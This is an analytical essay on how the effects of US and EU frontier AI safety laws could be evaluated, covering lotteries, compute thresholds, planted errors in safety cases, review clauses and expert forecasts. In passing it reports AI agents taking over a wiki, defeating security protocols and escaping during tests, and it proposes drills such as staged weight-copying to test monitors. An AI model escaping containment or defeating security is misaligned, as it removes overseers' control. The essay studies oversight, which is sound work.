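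A lottery would avoid this. There will probably be few approved verifiers in 2028. If more companies apply than the verifiers can assess, the state could draw lots to decide who goes first. The companies still waiting would also have volunteered, so they would be a fair comparison group until their turn comes.

SB 813 also covers all kinds of AI systems, so a lottery could include hundreds of companies, such as those that make medical or hiring software. That many companies would be enough to show whether verification changes how companies work. The results would be weaker evidence about frontier models, because checking a hiring tool for errors is very different from checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

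The next opportunity for a randomized comparison could be larger. Recommendations that the Governor of California published in November would require independent testing against state standards throughout a model's training and release. If the legislature adopts them, it could phase in the checks in random order. This comparison won't be possible if every developer has to meet every requirement on the same day, as happened with SB 53.

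### One model in every state

When a law starts in some places before others, researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the law = change where it applies − change where it does not

The change in places without the law serves as an estimate of how places with the law would have changed without it. This works only if outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, and if the law in one place doesn't affect the other.

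The dates of the American laws look ideal. California's duties began in January 2026, New York's begin in January 2027 and Illinois's audits in January 2028. But these laws apply to the same developers, who sell the same models in every state. Suppose the Illinois audits lead a developer to increase its safety testing from 100 hours per model to 150. People in Texas, which we can suppose has no such law, get the same model:

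- Illinois: 150 − 100 = 50 more hours
- Texas: 150 − 100 = 50 more hours
- Estimated effect: 50 − 50 = 0

The law caused the whole increase, but the method estimates its effect as zero. More data would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Comparing Europe with America has the same flaw whenever a developer releases the same model in both.

The method could still work for things that vary from place to place. A company might launch a product months later in Europe, or report an incident to the EU that it doesn't have to report to California, as OpenAI did after its agents took over a German wiki. Evaluators could list every known incident and compare which authorities learned of it and how soon. This would show whether a reporting duty gets information to officials, but not whether models became safer.

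Evaluators could also compare companies instead of places, because new companies will come under the laws. In Illinois, the audit duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that qualifies in 2029 could serve as a comparison for those already under audit. However, a company usually qualifies because its revenue has passed $500 million, and a company growing that fast would probably be hiring safety staff anyway.

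### The line at 10^26 operations

Legal thresholds allow another kind of comparison. If a duty applies only above a certain number, cases just above and just below it should be nearly alike except for the duty. A researcher could compare the safeguards of models trained with slightly more and slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, and attribute a sudden difference to the law.

This comparison fails if companies can choose which side of the threshold they fall on, so researchers look for clustering, an unusual number of cases just on the side companies prefer. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system reported many readings just below the pollution limit, and repeat measurements were typically higher.

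AI developers plan their computing budgets carefully, so they could easily stay below a threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He also said public estimates had typically been too high.

Kaplan's figure bears on the law only if it counts the same training as the law does. The Illinois definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois closely tracks the definitions in California and New York. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that a clarification on Twitter confirmed that Anthropic's figure also includes training after the first stage. The figure and the law therefore seem to count the same training, and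 most Claude models of 2026 probably fall outside the three states' definition of a frontier model. However, the definition doesn't mention the computing power that a larger model uses to generate training material for a smaller one, so it's unclear whether that counts.

Anthropic probably remains covered as a company, because a developer counts as a frontier developer once it begins to train a single model above the threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks the Mythos and Fable models may be above it. But the Illinois duties to publish a transparency report and to report critical safety incidents apply only to models above the threshold. An evaluator who assumed that every leading Claude model was covered would look for the law's effects in models it doesn't apply to.

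Kaplan's disclosure doesn't suggest that Anthropic was avoiding the law. He attributes recent gains mainly to better algorithms, and backslashN quotes him as writing that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations. A company that only wanted to avoid the threshold could have stopped just short of it. A formal test for clustering would need many more models. Even if five models fell close to the threshold, all below it, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × 0.5^5, or about 0.06.

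The disclosure helps this design in one respect, because the two groups are easier to compare if models below the compute threshold can be as capable as those above it. But evaluators would need each model's exact compute, which developers rarely publish. And when one company has models on both sides of the threshold, the same staff probably apply similar safeguards to both, which hides the law's effect, as selling one model in every state also does.

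### Errors planted on purpose

All these designs depend on someone noticing when a safeguard or an argument is bad. Evaluators can test this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires a monitor changes the facts at random and checks whether the monitor reports the change. Their own study didn't need planted changes because pollution varies enough from day to day.

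For AI safety cases, the test could run like this:

1. Experts write ten realistic safety cases and correct every serious error they can find.
2. They make a second version of each with one planted error. It might rely on test results from an older model, or present two arguments as independent when both depend on the same test.
3. Each reviewer gets five sound cases and five flawed ones, chosen at random, and never both versions of the same case.
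4. The experts count the planted errors that reviewers find and the objections they raise to sound cases.

Twelve reviewers would read 60 flawed cases between them. If they caught the errors in 36, the detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 72%. Accounting for differences in skill between reviewers would make the interval somewhat wider.

The sound cases matter because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. Suppose one in ten real safety cases has a serious flaw:

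| | Objects to flawed cases | Objects to sound cases | Chance that a case is flawed if the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious reviewer | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Selective reviewer | 70% | 10% | 44% |

The suspicious reviewer finds more flaws, but a regulator would soon learn to ignore the objections.

With more reviewers, the same test could compare ways of organising a review. Researchers could instruct a randomly chosen half to argue that the system is unsafe, which would test one remedy for the confirmation bias that worries Leveson. Or they could lead half to believe that the developer was paying them and might hire them again. Andrew Rae suggested experiments like these, which don't require a catastrophe, a control state or a law.

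Planted errors can only test for flaws that someone has already thought of, so a high detection rate would show that reviewers catch familiar mistakes. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully than usual. Secretly planting an error in a real audit would avoid that problem, but Illinois forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would be wise to get the state's agreement first.

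California could use planted errors to choose its verifiers. Applicants under SB 813 must demonstrate their competence, and the agency is still writing the criteria. It could ask each applicant to review a set of flawed safety cases, repeat the exercise every year with new ones, and publish the scores. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers, which must consider any conduct that casts doubt on their competence. A low score would be a good reason to investigate a verifier further.

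Unannounced exercises apply the same idea to safeguards. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of their ordinary audits, so they could have run their pollution controls only on those days, but they couldn't prepare for a surprise measurement. An AI tester could send dangerous requests from ordinary accounts on random days, or try to copy a dummy file labelled as model weights, and record how long the developer took to notice. The false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to come to light, and these exercises would measure such delays before anyone outside the company was affected.

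A developer could also use such exercises to test a change, such as a new monitor. It might first install the monitor on a randomly chosen half of its systems, then compare how many staged attacks its staff caught on each half. A few people would have to know about the exercises in advance so that nobody called the police or shut down a service, and they would have to avoid warning the team being tested. Staff who get used to drills may also mistake a real attack for a drill.

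### Ranking the designs

The table below ranks the designs from easiest to hardest. Its third column shows which links in the chain from rule to catastrophe each design tests. None tests the last link, from incidents to catastrophe.

| Design | Feasibility | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in safety cases | High: needs only documents and willing reviewers | Whether reviewers would notice a failure at the practice or safeguard link | Covers only errors that someone has thought of |
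| Unannounced exercises | High, with the developer's consent | Safeguards → incidents | Staged attacks may be easier to catch than real ones |
| Random close checks of commitments | Fairly high: could begin with the 2028 Illinois audits | Rule → practice | Developers may fix unchecked commitments too |
| Lottery for verification under SB 813 | Medium: needs more applicants than verifiers can handle | Rule → practice | Mostly covers companies without frontier models |
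| Randomly assigned auditors for whole developers | Low: probably needs a change in the law | Rule → practice → safeguards | Six developers are too few |
| Difference-in-differences between states or countries | Low, except for reporting and launch dates | Rule → practice | The same model is on sale everywhere |
| Comparison around 10^26 operations | Very low | Rule → practice → safeguards | Few models, and their compute is mostly secret |

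## What reviews, reports and expiry dates do AI laws contain?

Most of these designs need developers' cooperation or records, and a law can secure these by requiring an evaluation. The usual requirement is a post-implementation review, an official assessment of whether a law has met its aims. A sunset clause goes further and ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Britain's offshore safety rules have a review clause, and the regulator has already carried out a review under it.

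### A review on schedule

In 2015, Britain replaced most of its 2005 safety case rules with a version that added requirements from an EU directive passed in response to Deepwater Horizon. The government had to publish a review by July 2020 setting out the aims of the rules and assessing how far the rules had achieved them. It also had to consider whether less regulation could achieve the same aims, but not whether more regulation would achieve more.

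The evidence came from *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), written for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which helps enforce the rules. The plan for the review included the question of whether the risk of major accidents on offshore installations had fallen. To answer it, Burger asked operators, workers' safety representatives and HSE inspectors whether a safety case was the most effective way to control those risks. A separate question was whether the 2015 changes had further improved the regime.

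| Group | Agreed that a safety case is the most effective way | Agreed that the 2015 rules had further improved the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and others in the industry | 20 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Safety representatives | 12 of 14 | 7 of 15 |
| HSE inspectors | 13 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Burger concluded from the first column that the regime was still "fit for purpose". On the second question, some operators said the 2015 rules had brought only "minimal improvements". Workshops with 23 people, and 14 interviews, mostly confirmed these views.

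Burger cited no figures on accidents or gas leaks, although companies had been reporting leaks since 1992 and the Aberdeen economists had analysed thousands of them. The official data in the review concern the number of installations and the cost of the change. The review's evidence about risk was therefore the opinions of companies that had already paid for safety cases and of inspectors whose job is to assess them. Trade associations had passed the survey on to their members, and by Burger's figures, only 18 of the 72 companies that had moved to the new rules identified themselves as respondents.

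One operator disagreed strongly, calling the safety case a document "that few people read". Burger gave this little weight because nobody else had answered the question that way. But people in the workshops complained that some safety cases were over 1,000 pages long and that their size put workers off reading them. HSE, the regulator, reported in the review's main report, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), that safety cases were "losing their effectiveness" because of their size and complexity, but it still recommended keeping the rules.

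Costs were easier to check. Government economists had forecast that moving to the new rules would cost companies about £66 million, and Burger put the actual figure at about £43 million. The rules look much cheaper than expected, but part of the saving came from there being fewer installations:

- Forecast: 255 production installations × £180,000 + 131 others × £160,000 ≈ £67 million
- Actual number of installations at the forecast cost of each: 221 × £180,000 + 99 × £160,000 ≈ £56 million
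- Actual number at the actual cost: 221 × £140,000 + 99 × £120,000 ≈ £43 million

Nearly half of the gap, about £11 million, is therefore unrelated to how burdensome the rules were. HSE attributed the smaller number of installations to the oil and gas market.

The deadline also came too early. Companies had until July 2018 to move to the new rules, so when Burger surveyed them in 2019, some had only a year's experience of complying. HSE and the industry agreed that judging the continuing effects would take five years' experience, and left those effects to the next review. On safety, the regulator called it "a reasonable assumption" that protection had at least stayed the same, because the new rules kept all the old requirements. That is sensible, but it could have been concluded just by comparing the two sets of rules.

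The most useful evidence in the report is a single case under a new rule. The rule requires the safety regulator to tell the licensing authority when an operator can no longer work safely, and the authority must then end that operator's appointment. Like the replacement of six mooring lines in the 1990s, this case is a specific change that someone can trace to a specific power.

The 2005 rules got a much lighter review. By then they applied only to inland waters such as estuaries, where nobody was producing oil or gas. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2020) drew on two survey questions and an expert's review of documents, and recommended keeping the rules in case drilling started there. It could confirm that the rules reduced paperwork, which was one of their original aims. Over 25 years, a typical production platform would have to make about 6 submissions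 instead of 16. Inspectors were also expected to use the time saved to make platforms safer, but this was much harder to check, and the review gave no figures on it.

The regulator decided how much work to put into these reviews based partly on political visibility, economic impact and the number of businesses affected. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the last criterion could lead to a small review of an AI law even if the possible disaster is enormous.

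### What the AI laws require

None of the four AI laws copies the British clause exactly. The table lists their main reporting and review duties, and its EU entry describes the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | Who reports | When | Question | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Do the definitions still cover the right models and companies? | Recent research, other governments' thresholds, outside comments | Recommendations to the legislature |
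| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | What critical safety incidents has it reviewed? | Reports from developers and the public | Anonymised report to the legislature and governor |
| SB 53 | Attorney general | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | What have developers' employees reported? | Whistleblower reports | Anonymised report to the legislature and governor |
| RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | What incidents have occurred? | Developers' reports | Summary of incidents |
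| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditors | Yearly from 2028 | Has the developer substantially complied? | Unredacted company documents | Audit report |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | First by 1 January 2029 | What incidents have occurred? | Developers' reports | Summary of incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | By August 2029, then every four years | How is the act working, and does enforcing it require a new EU agency? | Information from member states and EU bodies | Public report, with proposed amendments where appropriate |
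| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and the European AI Board | Regularly, with no fixed date | Is the Code achieving its aims? | Not specified | Revision of the Code as appropriate |

The duties in the table would show lawmakers how many incidents officials know about, whether companies kept their promises, and whether the law covers the right companies. None of them expressly requires anyone to estimate what the risk would have been without the law. SB 53 has no expiry date either.

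The yearly review of SB 53's definitions may matter most in practice. The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outsiders would struggle to do so under the present threshold because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, some observers also worry that companies will stay just below the threshold to avoid the law. The threshold can miss highly capable models even when nobody is trying to avoid it, as with most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

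The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass. A lower threshold would also cover more models, so the state would need to publish figures under both definitions for a few years to keep its totals comparable.

The EU comes closest to requiring a real evaluation. Besides the general review due in 2029, the Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. It must also assess enforcement by August 2031. By 2029, the duties for general-purpose models will have applied for four years, so the Commission will have more experience to draw on than the British regulator had.

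But the act gives the Commission little guidance on how to measure success. For a related report due in 2028, Article 112 lists the resources of national authorities, the penalties they have imposed, the technical standards adopted, and the number of companies entering the market. Good results on all four would not show whether any model had become harder to misuse.

### California's report of November 2026

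California proposed changes to SB 53 before its first yearly reports came out. On 18 November 2026, the governor released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared by the state's Government Operations Agency.

Governor Newsom commissioned the work in September in response to a series of alarming events. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), cites apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked alone or together to defeat security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) adds that a researcher had set off a panic that month by resigning from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Newsom gave the agencies until 16 November, just over eight weeks.

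He had also largely set the direction of the recommendations. According to Kuang, he asked in the order how to require outside evaluation of models, independent verification of companies' frameworks and an emergency "kill switch", and how to widen incident reporting to include losses of control. All of these would add to the law. A review under the British clause instead considers whether less regulation would be enough. Even so, the British regulator found no requirements to remove, while California's officials recommended additions much like those in the order.

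The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts on technology and its governance. In summarizing the report, the Governor of California argues mainly from the recent escapes and from companies' efforts to have AI systems design their successors. The summary gives no estimate of how SB 53 had changed developers' practices or the level of risk. Bommasani and colleagues used a broader range of evidence in the expert report behind SB 53. They drew on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations, but had no frontier AI law in force to evaluate.

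Judging by the state's own account, the November report adds little as a review of SB 53's effect. It makes more sense as a response to gaps in the law, and legislators can see some of those gaps without estimating the law's effect. For example, when a state official says that an attack by 700 AI agents did not meet the threshold for reporting, the definition is clearly too narrow.

The case for the other recommendations is less direct. The report proposes independent safety testing throughout training and release, but several of the incidents that prompted the report began in tests. More testing could give models more chances to escape, so this proposal depends heavily on the report's call for companies to develop verified protocols for containing their models and shutting them down. The proposed power to cap AI systems that design their own successors addresses a danger that mostly hasn't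 arisen yet, so past incidents are no evidence of how well a cap would work.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move fast on legislation after taking office in January. The first yearly reports under SB 53 are due at about the same time, so legislators could draft its replacement before reading them. If they pass major amendments in 2027, evaluators will have only a year or two of data on the original law.

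That may well be the right choice if the danger is growing, but it weakens the argument by Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers that SB 53 will supply evidence for later laws. So far, the strongest evidence for changing SB 53 has come from incidents that it did not require anyone to report.

### Should an AI law expire?

The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress would override state AI laws, but the override would expire after three years. The state laws could then apply again unless Congress acted, and Congress would have to make that decision without the evidence that the Illinois audits should have supplied.

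There are some good arguments for putting a time limit on the safety rules themselves. Without one, the easiest decision is to keep a law, as the British regulator did based on a few dozen favourable opinions. An expiry date forces legislators to look at the law again and gives its supporters a reason to collect evidence while it is in force. It also limits the damage from a bad guess, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations that might have been reasonable in 2025 but could be nearly useless by 2030. And some legislators who would reject a permanent rule might accept a temporary one.

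The expiry date will most likely arrive after a period without a catastrophe, whether or not the law works. In the earlier example of a law that halves a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of five years without one is about 95% if the law works and 90% if it does nothing. After five such years, a legislator who started out undecided would be only about 51% confident that the law works. The companies will be able to put a figure on their costs, as the oil companies did, but nobody will be able to put a reliable figure on the catastrophes avoided. In a vote on renewal, that imbalance favours letting the law lapse.

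A law can also expire without anyone deciding that it should. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk American chemical plants to have federally approved security plans. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted almost unanimously to extend the programme, but the Senate did not pass an extension in time, and federal inspections under the standards stopped. If an AI law lapsed this way, developers could drop safeguards that most legislators wanted to keep.

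An approaching expiry date could change what companies do. A developer might delay building an expensive monitoring system if the duty to have one could expire in two years. It might also comply unusually well in the law's final year, hoping to persuade legislators that voluntary rules would be enough.

If a law expired, evaluators could see which practices companies kept without it. If a developer stopped publishing its risk assessments the following month, it had probably been publishing them because of the law. If it continued, the law might no longer have been necessary, or the developer might have expected it to return. Such direct evidence about practice is rare, but getting it would be a poor reason to end a safeguard against mass deaths.

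A better compromise would be to let the details expire but keep the duties. For example, the compute threshold could lapse after three years and be replaced by a fallback definition that a regulator had prepared in advance. Legislators could also require a vote on the whole law by a fixed date, but keep it in force if they failed to hold one. This would still force a decision, without the risk that the law lapses because legislators ran out of time.

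### Clauses that would help later evaluators

The most urgent clause is a requirement to collect baseline data. New York's law takes effect in less than four weeks, so most of its baseline must come from companies' existing records. Illinois has more time because its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. During 2027, the state could ask each large developer how many hours it spends testing a model, how many days pass between the final results and the release, and how long skilled outsiders need to break the model's safeguards. Auditors could collect the same figures starting in 2028. The baseline would already include the effects of California's law, so comparing it with the later figures could show only what Illinois's law had added.

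Researchers would also need access to the evidence. When a company redacts a document that it publishes under SB 53, it must keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies may therefore start discarding the unredacted versions of January 2026 documents in January 2031, and the California Legislature gave researchers no right to see them before then. It also exempted incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests, for understandable security reasons. The legislature could extend the five-year period and let approved researchers read all these records under strict confidentiality. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent, since it lets vetted researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks.

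A review clause should specify the measures as well as the question. The British review started with the question of whether risk had fallen but ended with a count of people who liked safety cases. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the reviewer to report incidents by severity, the results of repeated attacks on safeguards, and the decisions that companies changed because of the law. It could also require the reviewer to explain any gaps in the data. The reviewer should say in advance which results would count for or against the law.

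A body other than the enforcing agency, with its own budget, should review the law. Inspectors should give evidence because they know the most about how the law operates, but they are badly placed to report that their own work has made no difference.

Finally, the deadline should run from the date companies must comply, not the date the law passes. For Illinois, a first review in 2030 could cover two years of audits and check whether developers had changed their practices. A second review a few years later could look for changes in how well safeguards withstand attack. Asking for a verdict on catastrophic risk in either review would probably produce another survey.

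## How much evidence should a rule need when its effect cannot be measured?

Legislators have to decide whether to pass, keep or repeal an AI law even if no review can measure how many catastrophes it prevents, so they will have to rely on somebody's judgement. When the British offshore regulator relied on such judgement, it mostly asked companies and inspectors whether they approved of the rules. Researchers have found more useful questions to ask, though the answers are still opinions.

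### Two panels of experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Because they don't argue face to face, the most senior person has less influence. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study run for the research organisation RAND. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 kinds of measure that might give developers a reason to make catastrophes less likely.

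The panel considered most of the measures to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and it became more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. It thought these were the most and least promising:

- **Most promising:** incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards.
- **Least promising:** mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards, and government restrictions on who may do what.

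The low rating for mandatory audits is limited evidence against Illinois's requirement, because the experts did not estimate how much each measure would reduce risk. They could have rated audits low because they doubted that audits work, thought them too expensive or expected no legislature to require them. The panel also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years. Illinois passed its audit requirement 17 months after the study ended, so any part of the low rating that reflected political pessimism is out of date there.

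A larger panel leaned toward the opposite view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on the current path, and thought that voluntary action by developers needed to be backed by rules and enforcement. The panels answered different questions, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but a legislator could get very different advice about voluntary standards depending on which panel they consulted.

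### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked for numbers. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions. The median expert gave these answers:

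| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against misuse | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were protections against jailbreaks, model weights that developers keep to themselves, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Their estimated effect is the difference between the last two rows:

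1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

These are conditional forecasts. A forecaster makes one prediction with the rule in place and one without it, assuming AI is equally capable in both cases. The difference between the two is an estimate of the rule's effect, which an evaluator can't observe directly because the world either has the rule or doesn't. Forecasters can make this estimate before anyone adopts the rule or an epidemic occurs.

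We can't tell how much of the 0.85-point reduction comes from safeguards at AI companies and how much from those at DNA suppliers, because the estimate covers them as a package. None of the four AI laws requires closed weights or DNA screening. The figure is also the difference between two medians, which may not equal the median of the experts' individual estimates of the effect. Finally, forecasters may underestimate the effect of screening if they think governments would require it only after a frightening attack, because they may then imagine a more dangerous world when they imagine one with screening.

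### How good are the forecasters?

Nobody can tell from one year's outcome whether a forecast of a 0.3% chance of an epidemic that year was accurate, because the most likely result would be no epidemic even if the true chance were 3%.

Researchers can score forecasts of nearer-term events, and the results have been poor. In one study, most participants expected AI to match a team of virologists on a virology test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

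Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, then tested 77 forecasters on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks with or without AI. This time the forecasters expected too much of AI:

| Median forecast of novices completing the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
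| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial detected no benefit. The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them.

Learning the trial's results barely changed the forecasts of a major outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. So small a change may be reasonable, since a trial of 2025 models is a poor guide to 2028. The forecasters also disagreed widely at the start, when the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but people who see each other's answers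 can converge on a wrong one.

In the same survey, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of the yearly risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So if a safeguard brought the success rate back down to 5%, these forecasters would presumably expect it to cut the yearly risk by about 0.4 percentage points. This gives evaluators a rough way to convert a result that researchers can measure into an estimate of a risk they can't.

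Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probability estimates of human extinction from AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse. A good record on elections is therefore almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

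Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one, because many AI researchers joined the field believing that AI can change the world, and people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. The estimate also depends on which experts are asked. In a 2022 tournament they describe, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

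Epidemics are more familiar than extinction, and researchers can test some of the steps that lead to an epidemic. But the objection about tiny probabilities applies to both. It seems unwise to let a law depend on whether the right figure is 0.2% or 0.3%.

### Does asking for evidence favour inaction?

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI bill in 2024, he wrote that any approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

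In the report that Newsom then commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues also accepted history and simulations as evidence. They recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that give later lawmakers more information. Their proposals included disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harms that occur after release.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against requiring evidence before regulating, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to reveal, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. Researchers study what is easy to measure. Lawmakers who wait for better evidence are therefore relying partly on companies that would prefer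 not to supply it.

Casper and colleagues also cite historical cases. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. These cases are a good reason not to read too much into a record that shows no clear harm, but Casper and colleagues chose them knowing how they ended. Fears about embedded chips before the year 2000 also sounded urgent, but tests showed they were exaggerated by a factor of thousands.

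Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which govern how they do it (like a requirement to print nutrition facts). They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, risk assessments by outsiders and incident reports.

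Once the argument is put this way, much of the disagreement disappears. Several of the 15 rules resemble what Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California, and SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules. California's November 2026 proposals mix process rules, such as better incident reporting, with substantive ones, such as a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Both camps should want more evidence for the cap than for better incident reporting.

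Casper and colleagues call the downside of a simple registration rule "practically negligible". This is probably true of registration but less true of process rules in general, since the National Academies' committee found that safety planning can become mere paperwork.

### Precaution or resilience?

Some people would regulate AI even without much evidence. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the option with the best worst case, a rule economists call maximin. If the worst case without regulation is extinction and the worst case with it is a slower industry, maximin favors regulation. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) adds that people can sometimes foresee a disaster without any statistics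 on it, as geologists did before Mount St Helens erupted after more than a century of quiet, though they had other volcanoes to learn from.

Maximin works badly when regulation also has a terrible worst case, such as delaying a model that could have helped to design a vaccine just before a pandemic. Maximin also ignores how likely each outcome is, so on its own it would justify ruinous spending to make the worst case slightly better. Tokson avoids these conclusions by granting that a rule may be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. That is sensible, but it still requires policymakers to estimate both.

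Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. Kapoor and Narayanan made the case at more length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting what companies release relies on a single point of control and works for a few months at most, until similar models appear elsewhere. Screening DNA orders or strengthening the computer systems of hospitals and power grids helps no matter who built the model, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI.

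Resilience is also easier to evaluate, at least in part. Hospitals suffer ordinary cyberattacks every year, so researchers can measure whether better-defended ones lose fewer days of work. Testers can check DNA screening by placing suspicious orders and seeing which suppliers fill them. But it is as hard to observe whether screening has ever prevented a pandemic as it is to observe the effect of an AI law.

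Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little of this, because it requires coordination across many agencies and budgets. They object mainly to limits on what companies may release, and they list transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides of the debate support, so their argument is a weaker objection to the existing laws than it may seem.

### A rule that costs $100 million a year

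An invented example helps to compare these positions. A rule costs companies and the government $100 million a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. That is roughly 100,000 deaths if each counts as a loss of $10 million. The rule breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability by:

$100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

Cutting the annual risk from 0.30% to 0.29% would be enough to justify the rule's cost. By the method used earlier, it would take about 30,000 quiet years to favour "the rule works" by 20 to 1. Even a rule that removed the whole 0.3%, and was worth thirty times its cost, would need about 1,000. Anyone who insists on seeing fewer catastrophes before supporting a rule would reject both, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as attacks on safeguards or user trials.

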